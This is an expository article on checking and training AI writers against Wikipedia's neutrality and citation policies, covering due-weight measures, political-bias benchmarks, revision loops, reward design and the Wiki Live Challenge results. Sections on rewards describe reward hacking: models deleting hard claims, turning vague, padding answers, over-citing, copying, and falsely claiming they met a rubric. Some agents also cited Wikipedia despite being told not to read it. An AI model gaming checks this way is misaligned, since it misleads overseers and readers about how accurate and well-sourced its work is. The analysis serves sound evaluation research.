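The article creates a false balance, and an editor would have to shift 40 percent of its coverage to the majority view.

Wikipedia's policy contains no such formula, and a low distance would not guarantee compliance. Leaving out the minority view entirely would give a distance of only 0.1, although editors must include every significant view. If the minority view had one-thousandth of the coverage, like modern belief in a flat Earth, leaving it out would be correct. The formula can't distinguish a wrongful omission from a proper one unless someone sets a threshold for significance.

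The result also depends on how the checker groups viewpoints. Suppose 10 percent of the coverage blames the Port Ellery plant for the decline in seals, 45 percent blames fishing and 45 percent blames disease. An article that gives these explanations 10, 85 and 5 percent is at a distance of 0.4 from the coverage. If the checker merges fishing and disease into "causes other than the plant", the distance falls to zero.

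Measuring *q*ᵢ isn't straightforward either. A paragraph may describe a minority view in detail to explain why specialists reject it. If the checker credits the whole paragraph to the minority, a careful rebuttal will look like undue weight. Counting words also misses framing. An article could devote nine-tenths of its text to the mainstream view but still overstate the minority view's support by opening with a claim that experts are divided.

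### Papers, reviews, news reports and copies

The hardest choice is what to count when measuring *p*ᵢ. Suppose the Port Ellery plant's effect on seals has become a public controversy. The table compares two possible articles about the controversy with four ways of counting the sources. All the numbers are invented.

| What the checker counts | Plant harmless / plant harmful | Distance of a 50/50 article | Distance of a 90/10 article |
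|---|---|---|---|
| 20 research papers | 18 / 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 reviews of the research | 4 / 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 60 news reports | 30 / 30 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100 web pages: the 60 reports and 40 copies of one of them | 30 / 70 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The 50/50 article is a clear case of false balance if the checker counts papers or reviews, but perfectly weighted if it counts news reports. If it counts every web page, the article appears to favor the mainstream view too much.

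For a biological question, editors would rely mainly on the reviews and papers. Counting them has limits, because 18 papers that reanalyze the same seal survey are not 18 independent findings. For a section on the public argument, editors could reasonably rely on the news reports. So the checker has to identify what kind of question a passage addresses before it can select which sources to count.

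The 40 copies shouldn't count separately for either purpose, but models are easily swayed by repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 models two tables that gave conflicting values for the same detail about an invented person, place or event. Each table was attributed to an invented source, and the models had to choose between the two values. They consistently preferred values from a government agency or newspaper to those from a private individual or social media user.

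The researchers then set one government source against social media in three ways:

- When two users each posted the same table, all 13 models switched to the users' answer.
- When the same user's table simply appeared twice, they all switched again, although there was no second witness.
- When a single table carried both users' names, they stayed with the government.

On average, the first two arrangements moved the models' preferences by 34 and 30 percentage points, and the third moved them by only 6. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. A model that weighs sources this way will favor a news agency story reprinted on 40 websites over a careful review that appears once.

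Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better. Combined with a credibility prompt, it cut the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79 percent. These were fairly small, open models that had to answer without reasoning first, so a current research agent might do better. A program can also remove exact copies before a model sees them. Rewritten copies are harder to catch, because the program has to distinguish a newspaper that paraphrased an agency report from one that confirmed the story independently.

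Errors in reliability ratings also affect the distance. Suppose 50 reliable left-leaning outlets support a policy and 50 reliable right-leaning ones oppose it. A checker that wrongly rejects 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second will count 45 outlets in favor and 35 against, or 56 percent to 44. An article that splits its space evenly would then be at a distance of 0.06, and changing it to match that count would introduce a bias that wasn't there. These error rates are made up, but Loru and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

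### What existing tests capture

No current benchmark measures this distance for an encyclopedia article. Several measure something related, such as whether a text includes the different views at all. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2024) gave models ten news articles about the same event and checked how much of the differing information appeared in the models' summaries. GPT-4 covered less than 40 percent.

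A test of this kind catches omissions that barely change the distance. But it gives a summary the same credit whether it mentions a view briefly or at length, so the 50/50 and 90/10 articles could both get full marks. It can even encourage false balance, because the safest way to score well is to include every view in the sources, including fringe theories.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, the study that used product reviews, comes closer to measuring proportion. It tests whether a summary covers each document equally well, whatever opinion the document expresses. Nine favorable reviews and one hostile one should therefore produce a mostly favorable summary. Applied to the web pages about Port Ellery, the same rule would count the copied story 41 times.

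WikiContradict tests how a model answers a question about two passages that contradict each other. A correct answer has to reflect both. Bayer reports that the benchmark has 253 test cases, drawn from about 1,200 Wikipedia articles that editors had tagged as contradictory. The models struggled, particularly when the contradiction was only implied. Reporting both passages is right if they are equally credible, but it creates false balance if one is much less reliable or out of date. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can tell these cases apart.

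*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, by Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, describes CLAIRE, a system that searches all of Wikipedia for contradictions. Given a single fact, a language model searches other articles for conflicting information, looks up confusing names and technical terms, and uses what it finds to search again. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia.

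The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these (3.3 percent of the sample) contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The researchers describe this as "at least 3.3 percent" because CLAIRE will have missed some contradictions. The sample is small, and the 99 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 5.0 percent.

They also built a harder test set by selecting facts that seemed likely to be inconsistent and having people check them. CLAIRE scored highest of the automatic systems, with an AUROC of 75.1 percent. AUROC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen fact that contradicts something than to a randomly chosen fact that doesn't. Guessing would get 50 percent, and CLAIRE puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. That is too unreliable for automatic correction, but it still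 helped eight experienced editors, who found about 65 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice.

More than half of the contradictions in the test set were numerical. In a typical example, the summary box of an article on a French dukedom gave 1492 as the year the dukedom was created. The first duke was born that year and received the title in 1515. An editor can settle a conflict like this by checking the sources and deleting the wrong number.

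A disagreement between viewpoints is different from a factual error, because a neutral article may have to keep both sides. CLAIRE sometimes fails to distinguish them. It may treat a statement that Alice believes the Earth is flat as contradicting one that Bob believes it is round, and it has flagged legitimate differences between scholars as errors. A program that deleted one side of such a disagreement would break the neutrality policy. CLAIRE can help locate a disagreement, but it cannot measure how much space each side should get.

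### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies have a different reason to measure neutrality, since their chatbots answer people of every political persuasion. OpenAI published its test in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It consists of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. An LLM judge looks for five faults in the answers:

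- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue that has several legitimate ones
- declining to answer without good reason

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay arguing that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other for an essay arguing the same for the Republican approach. A judge scores even-handedness by comparing the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Two further scores record how often the model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66 percent (Llama 4) to 97 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

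Neither test compares an answer with the literature on its subject, so neither has anything like *p*ᵢ. Anthropic's main score rewards symmetry between the two answers. OpenAI's test leaves more room for proportion because it penalizes omitting a view only if that view is legitimate. But the judge has no set of sources to check, so it relies on its training to determine which views are legitimate.

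### When symmetry and due weight conflict

If an answer gives two views equal space, its distance from the sources is |*p*₁ − 0.5|, where *p*₁ is the first view's share in reliable sources. This distance is zero when the sources divide evenly and small when they nearly do, so on many political questions an even-handed answer will be close to a duly weighted one.

Due weight and equal treatment conflict on factual questions that specialists consider settled. If 97 percent of the reliable coverage supports one answer, as it easily could on whether vaccines cause autism, an article that gives each side half its space is at a distance of 0.47 from that coverage. A similar problem arises when a model writes one essay for each side. If the evidence is lopsided, the model can give both essays equally strong evidence only by exaggerating one case or holding back on the other.

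What the user asked for also matters. Someone who requests a persuasive essay knows it will be one-sided, and it would be unfair to write one for one party but refuse the other. Readers of an encyclopedia article expect it to describe the state of knowledge. A model could, without contradiction, write equally good essays for both parties and give one party's position a single sentence in an article. The conflict becomes serious when developers use an even-handedness score to judge or train encyclopedic writing.

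The best argument for symmetry is that it doesn't require anyone to decide which sources are reliable. A measure of due weight does, and any slant in that decision carries over into a result that is then presented as neutral. Critics of Wikipedia, including its co-founder Larry Sanger, who rejects due weight, say its choice of sources already favors one side. Symmetry also suits questions of value. Reliable sources can establish what a tax raises and who pays it, but counting articles by economists doesn't settle whether the tax is fair. And a symmetry test is easy to repeat, because anyone can swap the parties' names in a prompt and compare the answers.

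But treating positions symmetrically also requires someone to choose which positions to pair. Once a fringe position is included in the test, it is entitled to half the space, and the midpoint moves whenever a party adopts a more extreme view. Due weight protects readers who don't have time to examine the evidence. If an article gives equal space to two sides when experts are split 90/10, every sentence may be accurate, yet readers will come away wrong about what most experts think, which is what an encyclopedia is best placed to tell them. The drawback of due weight is that when the experts are wrong, the article will also be wrong until the literature changes.

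Wikipedia's policy requires proportion, so a checker that enforces it should measure proportion rather than symmetry. An article could raise its symmetry score by breaking the policy. Symmetry is more useful for testing the checker. A developer could take two scientific findings with similar support, one unwelcome to many people on the left and the other to many on the right, such as the safety of approved genetically modified foods and the human causes of climate change. The checker should allow dissenters about the same space in both articles. Developers can test reliability ratings the same way, by comparing the checker's ratings of left-wing and right-wing outlets that experts rate equally. The models that Loru and colleagues examined would have failed this test.

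## Building the policies into how a model writes

The checkers described so far judge text that already exists. Developers can also build the policies into how a model writes by putting the rules in its prompt, having it check and revise its draft, making it choose quotations before it writes, or training it on a checker's scores. All four methods make compliant text more common, but only quoting offers a firm guarantee, which covers just the quoted words. Training changes a model's writing most, but it also rewards the model for exploiting the checker's mistakes.

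### Putting the policy in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the model the rule. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, placed one sentence of Wikipedia's neutrality policy before each question they put to PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The sentence was an instruction to cover every significant view fairly and proportionately. The questions were about contested topics in the United States, such as nuclear energy and voter ID laws.

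On 30 topics, an LLM judge rated 43 percent of the answers neutral without the instruction and 80 percent with it. The effect was far larger than the one Ashkinaze and colleagues found when they added a definition of neutrality to prompts for judging sentences. The likely reason is that six of the ten question templates took a side or asked for only one, and with the instruction, the model had to cover the other sides anyway. That changes the task more than it teaches neutrality. The instruction didn't always work. When a user who opposed online anonymity asked for arguments against it, PaLM 2 still listed five against and none in favor.

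The answers also became vaguer. The share that gave supporting details, such as facts or statistics, fell from 55 to 31 percent, and the share that oversimplified the issue rose from 27 to 57 percent. An answer can easily sound neutral by saying only that some people support a policy and others oppose it.

A prompt can't supply the knowledge that a rule depends on. PaLM 2 had no sources to read, so it could judge what was proportionate only from memory. Rules about text the model has been given are more promising. For example, a prompt in *TSM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, instructs a model to write an article's opening summary. Apart from basic facts, the summary should contain nothing significant that the article's body doesn't cover. The model has the body and can compare the two, but nothing ensures that it will.

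### Draft, check and revise

A developer can add a checker and send the failures back. STORM, the article-writing system whose links between sources editors often couldn't verify, has no such step. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026), in *Wyvern*, built a report writer that does. After it finishes a draft, it works through these steps:

1. A language model splits each paragraph into single claims, which all share the paragraph's citations.
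2. A second model compares each claim with summaries of the cited sources.
3. If a claim seems unsupported, the model checks it again against the full sources and records a reason.
4. A third model rewords the claim if it is only imprecise, and otherwise deletes it.
5. A final pass adjusts the headings to fit the changed text.

On 27 technical reports, these steps raised citation recall from 61 to 74 percent and citation precision from 67 to 75 percent. When Motetti and colleagues counted only paragraphs with citations, recall rose from 84 to 95 percent. The two recall figures after revision, 74 and 95 percent, imply that about a fifth of the claims still had no citation.

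Other systems try to address that problem. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) looks for evidence for each uncited factual sentence and adds a citation only if the evidence supports the sentence. *RH-RAG* (2026) runs a new search for each failed claim before rewriting it, which could preserve a true claim that has the wrong source.

Citation recall goes up whether the program repairs a claim or deletes it, so the score improves even when the program deletes a sound claim because the checker missed the evidence for it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) proposes limiting the number of rounds and leaving unresolved claims in the text with a visible flag, like Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag.

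A limit on rounds is also a safeguard against lucky passes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 20 percent of unsupported claims, and a model keeps rewording one such claim without fixing it. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the claim passes within three tries is

1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent

So a claim that survives the loop may still be unsupported. The loop would also miss most synthesis, because Wyvern tests each claim separately against all of the paragraph's sources combined.

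Revision can damage parts of a text that had nothing wrong with them. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five research agents feedback on their own reports. When the feedback named one missing point, the agents added it more than 90 percent of the time, but on average they also weakened or lost 31 percent of the points already in the report. When asked to change only the formatting, they damaged 21 percent. Perplexity's agent, told only to reflect on its report and revise it, returned a report with no citations 68 percent of the time.

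Handing the revision to a separate model helped only partly. With OpenAI's agent, it cut the share of damaged points from 30 to 11 percent, but the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30 percentage points from the first draft, compared with 22 when the agent revised its own work. The agents were not the strongest available, and Chen, Li and colleagues did not establish how much a better model would help. Smaller edits are an obvious precaution. RH-RAG rewrites only the sentences that failed, and a program could enforce this by rejecting any revision that changes any other sentence.

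The loop also needs a checker that judges better than the writer does. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that small models can correct themselves only with a strong external checker. *FineRef* (2026) instead trains the writer to revise, rewarding it for identifying its own citation errors and for improving on its first attempt. It also rewards the quality of the first attempt; otherwise, a model could earn more for improvement by starting with a worse draft.

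### Choosing the quotations first

A model that writes first and looks for evidence later may find none. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses the order. The model selects short passages from the sources and then writes from them, so it already has a precise citation for what it writes. This cut the time people needed to check the facts by almost half, because they had far less text to read for each claim.

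*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes how a program can also prevent a model from inventing quotations. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It may use any token while writing a claim, but once it opens a quotation, the program blocks every token that would not continue a passage in the source. The quotation therefore has to match the source word for word, and no judge has to confirm it.

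That guarantee doesn't cover the claim. A model could quote the newspaper exactly on the Port Ellery plant's design target and still write that the plant "has supplied" 40 percent of the town's water. But with the quotation beside the claim, the reader could at least notice the difference.

An accurate quotation can also mislead when it is taken out of context. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) gives the example of a system asked what happened to the fourth member of the group Destiny's Child. The system answered with real quotations from an interview with LaTavia Roberson, beginning "I never left Destiny's Child", but did not say who was speaking. In an encyclopedia, this would present one person's account of a dispute as the article's own.

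Selecting passages first also fixes the article's balance before the model starts writing. If it picks nine passages about the plant's cost and none about seals, the article will leave out the seals even if the model writes accurately. An encyclopedia also can't consist mainly of quotations, so the model has to summarize, which brings back the risk of claiming more than the passage does.

### Training a model to give neutral answers

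The methods above leave the model unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained PaLM 2 on only 300 examples covering 89 contested topics. Each example has a question, an answer, a neutrality rating and links to sources. Four writers of different nationalities and religions researched the topics and criticized one another's drafts. They wrote one-sided answers as well as neutral ones, because training can also use bad examples.

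Fourteen people rated the answers from 0 to 5, and each answer got three to five ratings. An answer with arguments only for a lower drinking age scored 0, while one with a reason on each side scored 4. The 172 answers that averaged at least 3 counted as neutral.

The training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained a reward model on all 300 examples to predict the human rating of an answer.
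2. They trained PaLM 2 to imitate the 132 best answers.
3. PaLM 2 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

They adjusted only a few million added parameters and left the rest of the model fixed. This kept the model from fitting the 300 examples too closely, as it did when they adjusted every parameter.

The table gives the results for the 30 topics that were not in the training data, with ten questions on each.

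| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral (percent) | Gives supporting details (percent) | Oversimplifies (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or training | 43 | 55 | 27 |
| Policy instruction | 80 | 31 | 57 |
| Instruction and imitation | 98 | 66 | 31 |
| Instruction, imitation and reinforcement learning | 99 | 86 | 9 |

Instructing the model and training it to imitate good answers produced nearly all the gain in neutrality. Reinforcement learning mostly made the answers more detailed and less simplistic. The judge, Google's Gemini 1.5, had agreed with the human labels 95 percent of the time, so the rise from 98 to 99 percent means little.

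These are impressive results for 300 examples, but the task is easier than Wikipedia's. Hoffmann and colleagues excluded topics with a scientific consensus, where false balance is the main danger. They also chose not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, which they acknowledge is in "stark contrast" with an encyclopedia's goal. The judge had only the question and the answer, so it couldn't assess whether an answer reflected the balance of the literature, and it didn't check the supporting details. One of the trained model's answers, about gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favor a party), included the claim that 18 states had laws against it but no citation. The researchers warn that the trained model still invents facts.

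### Rewarding citations and coverage

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent to write long answers with sources, using a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each question. A language model writes the first criteria after searching the web, so they can include facts that the agent ought to find. During training, the language model also compares several of the agent's answers to the same question and adds criteria for their strengths and faults. A program discards any criterion on which all the answers score the same.

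Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research at 64.9. On a benchmark of scientific questions that also grades citations, the agent's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. The training included a separate reward for good citations, but a comparison run without it did about as well, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the rubrics.

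A citation reward can also be looser than its name suggests. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the formula is

reward = 0.6 × citation F1 + 0.4 × format score

F1 here combines citation precision and recall. A report with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing would still earn 0.4. Under the judge's prompt, a statement is also "fully supported" if the source supports most of its information, so a model can earn full credit for a sentence with a small unsupported addition, such as "one of the first", that an editor would want a source for.

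### How dropping hard claims raises the score

Suppose a model writes ten claims about the Port Ellery plant. Six are easy, such as its location and opening date, and the cited sources support all six. The other four concern the plant's effect on seals, energy use, cost overruns and effect on water bills, and the sources support only one of them. The model can improve its score by leaving out all four.

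| | Supported claims | Total claims | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Article without the hard claims | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The second article has a perfect score, but it has lost a sound claim along with three bad ones and no longer covers anything people disagree about. If reliable sources mostly discuss those disputes, the article now breaks the rule on due weight.

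A model can also pass the check by being vague. Any source that shows the plant supplies 40 percent of the town's water also shows that it supplies some of it, so the weaker claim is at least as likely to pass. Training a model only on whether sources support its claims therefore rewards it for saying less, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

### Meta's factuality reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured this kind of gaming, which they call reward hacking. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, using a checker called VeriScore. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they built a version that takes less than five seconds.

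In one early experiment, researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer was nearly all true but said little about him. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

To prevent this, they gave the reward three parts:

reward = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *B*

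*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, so the first part rewards accuracy. The second part rewards detail. *B* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. *λ* sets the weight given to detail, and *μ* sets the weight given to the judge's preference.

They tried different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

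| What the reward included | Claims supported (percent) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and preference (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

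By the checker's measures, rewarding both accuracy and detail gave the highest accuracy, and more facts than rewarding accuracy alone. But GPT-4o, the judge, rated these answers lowest because the model had padded them with true but less relevant statements. Adding the judge's preference to the reward lowered accuracy by about seven points and raised the answers' ratings back above the original model's. Giving detail ten times the weight brought the padding back.

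Answers became shorter at an earlier stage, when the researchers trained the model to imitate the most accurate of ten sampled answers. The share of supported claims rose from 45 to 56 percent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell by a quarter.

The remedy works on average, but it doesn't protect hard claims from deletion. In the Port Ellery example, deleting the hard claims raises the first part of the reward from 7/11 to 6/7, a gain of 0.22. With *λ* = 0.01, the loss of detail lowers the reward by about 0.001, and the judge's preference can lower it by at most 0.1, so deletion would still increase the total reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also relied on automatic judges throughout, without having people check the answers.

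*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses omissions more directly by also rewarding an answer for covering a checklist of facts. But its checklist includes only facts that the original model could already state correctly. A checklist for Wikipedia would have to come from the reliable sources, and someone would have to decide which of their facts deserved space.

### Other ways to please a checker

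Rewarding a model for having enough citations encourages it to add more. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and describes an agent that cites every document it retrieved. The remedy is to penalize irrelevant citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses a cruder rule that penalizes a text with more than 3.5 citations per source. That would stop some padding, but it could also penalize an article that properly cites one good book many times.

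Copying is another shortcut, because a source always supports a sentence copied from it. In *DR Tulu*, the language model that writes the criteria can add one against copying when it detects it. Rewarding quotation has a similar weakness, because the score that *Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses to train a model to quote doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, although long ones are more useful to readers.

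Some models write that they have complied without doing so. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that during training, a model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing, and that the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion it marked as met.

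A better checker reduces gaming but doesn't end it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong checker. They then examined the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met. On medical questions with the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 percent of these new passes early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the strong checker, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or crediting an answer for something it only implied.

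Even a checker that applied the rubric correctly could make the writing worse. The three stronger models preferred the medical model trained with the strong checker to the original model on 86 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78 percent when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and far less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent depended on correctness or on leaving something out.

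That imbalance matters for Wikipedia because much of its policy consists of prohibitions. It is easier to list what a good article on desalination should mention than every way it could mislead. A rubric made mostly of things to mention would give a high score to a long article that covers everything but breaks several of the rules.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping a second checker out of training and watching the scores it gives. In the medical run with the weak checker, the training score kept rising until the end, but the model's performance on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues could also tell roughly when to stop without a second checker, by measuring how much the model's behavior still changed when they showed it the rubric. Stopping then would keep the best version of the model, but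 it wouldn't add anything the rubric had left out.

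## How AI-written articles score against the policies

A model can score well in training and still write badly, so its finished articles need to be tested separately. The most direct test had research agents write about subjects that already had good human-written articles. In December 2025, a judge model rated the best agent's articles about as neutral as Wikipedia's, but about a third of the agent's cited statements failed a check against the source. Wiki Education's staff found the same problem with citations, but much worse, in student articles that a detector had identified as AI-written.

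### The Wiki Live Challenge

Wang and colleagues started with the 304 Wikipedia articles created between March and December 2025 that had already become Good Articles. Most of the models were trained too early to have learned from them. The researchers ranked the articles by how many web sources they cited and how elaborate their structure was, excluded simple lists, and kept 100 across 15 fields. The agents' articles were therefore compared with articles that were well sourced even for Good Articles.

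In mid-December, 11 agents wrote about the same 100 subjects, with instructions not to read Wikipedia. The researchers scored the results in three ways:

- **Writing:** Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each agent's article against the human one on the 39 criteria mentioned earlier, of which 21 concern prose and the opening section, ten neutrality and eight breadth. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the agent won.
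- **Coverage:** A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the facts in the human article and looked for each one in the agent's article.
- **Citation support:** Gemini 2.5 Flash also checked the agent's statements against the web pages cited for them.

All figures in the table are percentages. LangChain is an open-source framework that can run on different models, so it appears twice.

| Agent | Writing, overall | Neutrality | Breadth | Wikipedia's facts covered | Statements supported |
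|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.3 | 46.1 | 67.1 | 28.8 | 67.0 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 59.9 | 21.0 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.2 | 26.1 | 59.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 25.1 | 57.4 |
| Grok Deep Search | 28.4 | 24.3 | 35.8 | 20.7 | 60.6 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4 | 20.4 | 37.6 | 29.2 | 28.3 |
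| Qwen 3 Max Deep Research | 25.2 | 27.7 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 61.4 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 20.7 | 19.4 | 27.3 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 19.1 | 16.1 | 31.1 | 23.0 | 37.1 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 15.1 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 22.7 | not scored |
| Deep Researcher | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 | not scored |

A writing score of 50 means the judge preferred the agent's article as often as the human-written Good Article. LangChain with GPT-5 won 54.2 percent of its neutrality comparisons, and Gemini 3 Pro won 58.3 percent of comparisons overall.

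Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a "substantial gap" separates current agents from human-written articles. That is true for nine of the 11 agents, none of which won more than 36 percent of its comparisons, but not for the writing of the top two, if the judge is reliable.

The lead on neutrality is small, though. The score comes from 1,000 verdicts, but the judge gave all ten verdicts on each article in a single answer, so those ten probably tend to agree. If they always agreed, the effective sample size would be 100, and the standard error would be 5 points. A score of 54.2 is therefore compatible with a tie.

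### How far to trust the judge

The judge's prompt contained the two articles and the criteria but no sources. Four of the ten neutrality criteria concern proportion, such as whether an article gives each aspect of its subject the weight it has in reliable publications. The judge could assess proportion only from memory or by using one article as a guide to the other.

The judge's neutrality verdicts also seem to depend on the general quality of the writing. Deep Researcher often stopped after very little research and submitted an incomplete article. It won only 1.9 percent of its neutrality comparisons, although an incomplete article need not be biased. One of the ten criteria discourages titles that combine alternative names, such as "Derry/Londonderry", which can hardly have mattered for most of these subjects. If the judge had picked at random on that criterion, Deep Researcher would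 have scored about 5 percent even if it had lost on the other nine. The judge apparently gave the point to whichever article was better overall. GPT-5's high neutrality score may also be partly due to fluent prose.

The main evidence for the judge is its 83.6 percent agreement with people across the 390 decisions reported earlier. Only 100 of those decisions, on ten pairs of articles, were about neutrality, and there is no separate agreement figure for them. The human annotators also worked from copies without references, so they couldn't check an article's balance against its sources either.

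Always choosing the human article is a tougher baseline than flipping a coin. Across all 11 agents, the judge chose the human article about 71 percent of the time. If the annotators did the same on their ten pairs, a program that always chose the human article would have agreed with them about 71 percent of the time. The weakest judge tested, at 72.3 percent agreement, would have been barely better.

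Random mistakes by the judge pull every score towards 50. If the judge erred equally often in both directions, an agent that people preferred only 13 percent of the time would score about 25. The weaker agents may be further behind than their scores in the table, but correcting for these mistakes would hardly change scores near 50.

A judge's consistent preference for one style of writing would do more damage, because it could put the wrong article ahead. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks taken from real requests to Perplexity's agent, shows how large such effects can be. According to Steel.dev, which ranks the results, changing the judge moves a system's score by 10 to 25 points. The top entries in that ranking are Anthropic models graded by another Anthropic model. In the Wiki Live Challenge, a Google model was the judge and a newer Google model came first overall. This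 result doesn't prove favoritism, but a drop of 10 points would put both leading agents below 50.

Gemini 3 Pro may have had another advantage. Despite the instructions, 23 percent of its statements cited the Wikipedia article it was competing with, as did 34 percent of Perplexity's. Wang and colleagues removed these statements before measuring coverage, but the writing test used the agents' whole articles. This is less of a concern for GPT-5's result in LangChain, since fewer than one in a thousand of its statements cited the Wikipedia article.

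Contested topics may be harder for agents than the typical Good Article subject. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) audited AI search engines and research agents and found that the agents' answers to debate questions remained highly one-sided. An agent that writes good articles about ants and video games could therefore still be a poor choice for an article on immigration.

Even a perfect judge of this kind couldn't enforce the policy on a new article, because it needs a human article on the same subject for comparison. Judging an article on its own requires ratings from experienced editors, and few such ratings exist. *WikiAnnotate* (Ross, 2026) describes a project by Wiki Education and university researchers to collect them. The project pays editors with at least 1,000 edits to rate articles on several aspects of quality, including faults typical of AI. The team plans to use the ratings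 to build a program that assesses articles against Wikipedia's policies. The existing quality model, which counts things like citations, headers and images, can't distinguish an expert's article from an AI imitation.

### Missing facts and unsupported statements

The best agent covered only 30.8 percent of the facts in the human articles. In the article on parasitic ants, the agents did well on the methods section but poorly on evolutionary relationships and defense, and they all missed precise figures such as gene counts.

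100 percent is not a realistic standard, so this result may be less poor than it looks. Two people who research the same subject separately will choose different details, and nobody measured how much of a Good Article a second experienced editor would reproduce. Still, part of the difference is probably a real shortfall, since the editors who read STORM's articles told Shao and colleagues that the articles were less informative than actual Wikipedia pages.

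Agents won fewer than 20 percent of writing comparisons in history and mathematics, but 56 percent in philosophy and religion. This ranking is rough because each field had only about seven articles on average. The pattern was clearer for readership, with agents doing better on subjects whose Wikipedia articles had more readers (a correlation of 0.48). Article length made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more material online. If so, agents will be weakest on obscure subjects, where Wikipedia probably most often lacks an article.

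For citations, the best result was 67.6 percent, again from LangChain with GPT-5. Its sources contradicted only about 3 percent of its statements. In most of the other failures, the checker found that the source neither supported nor contradicted the statement, which is a common problem with chatbot citations.

The test itself probably caused some of those failures. If a statement had no citation of its own, the program assigned it to the next citation in the text, even though the writer may have meant that citation to support only one sentence. Some cited pages were also behind paywalls. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues treat the figure as a supplementary measure.

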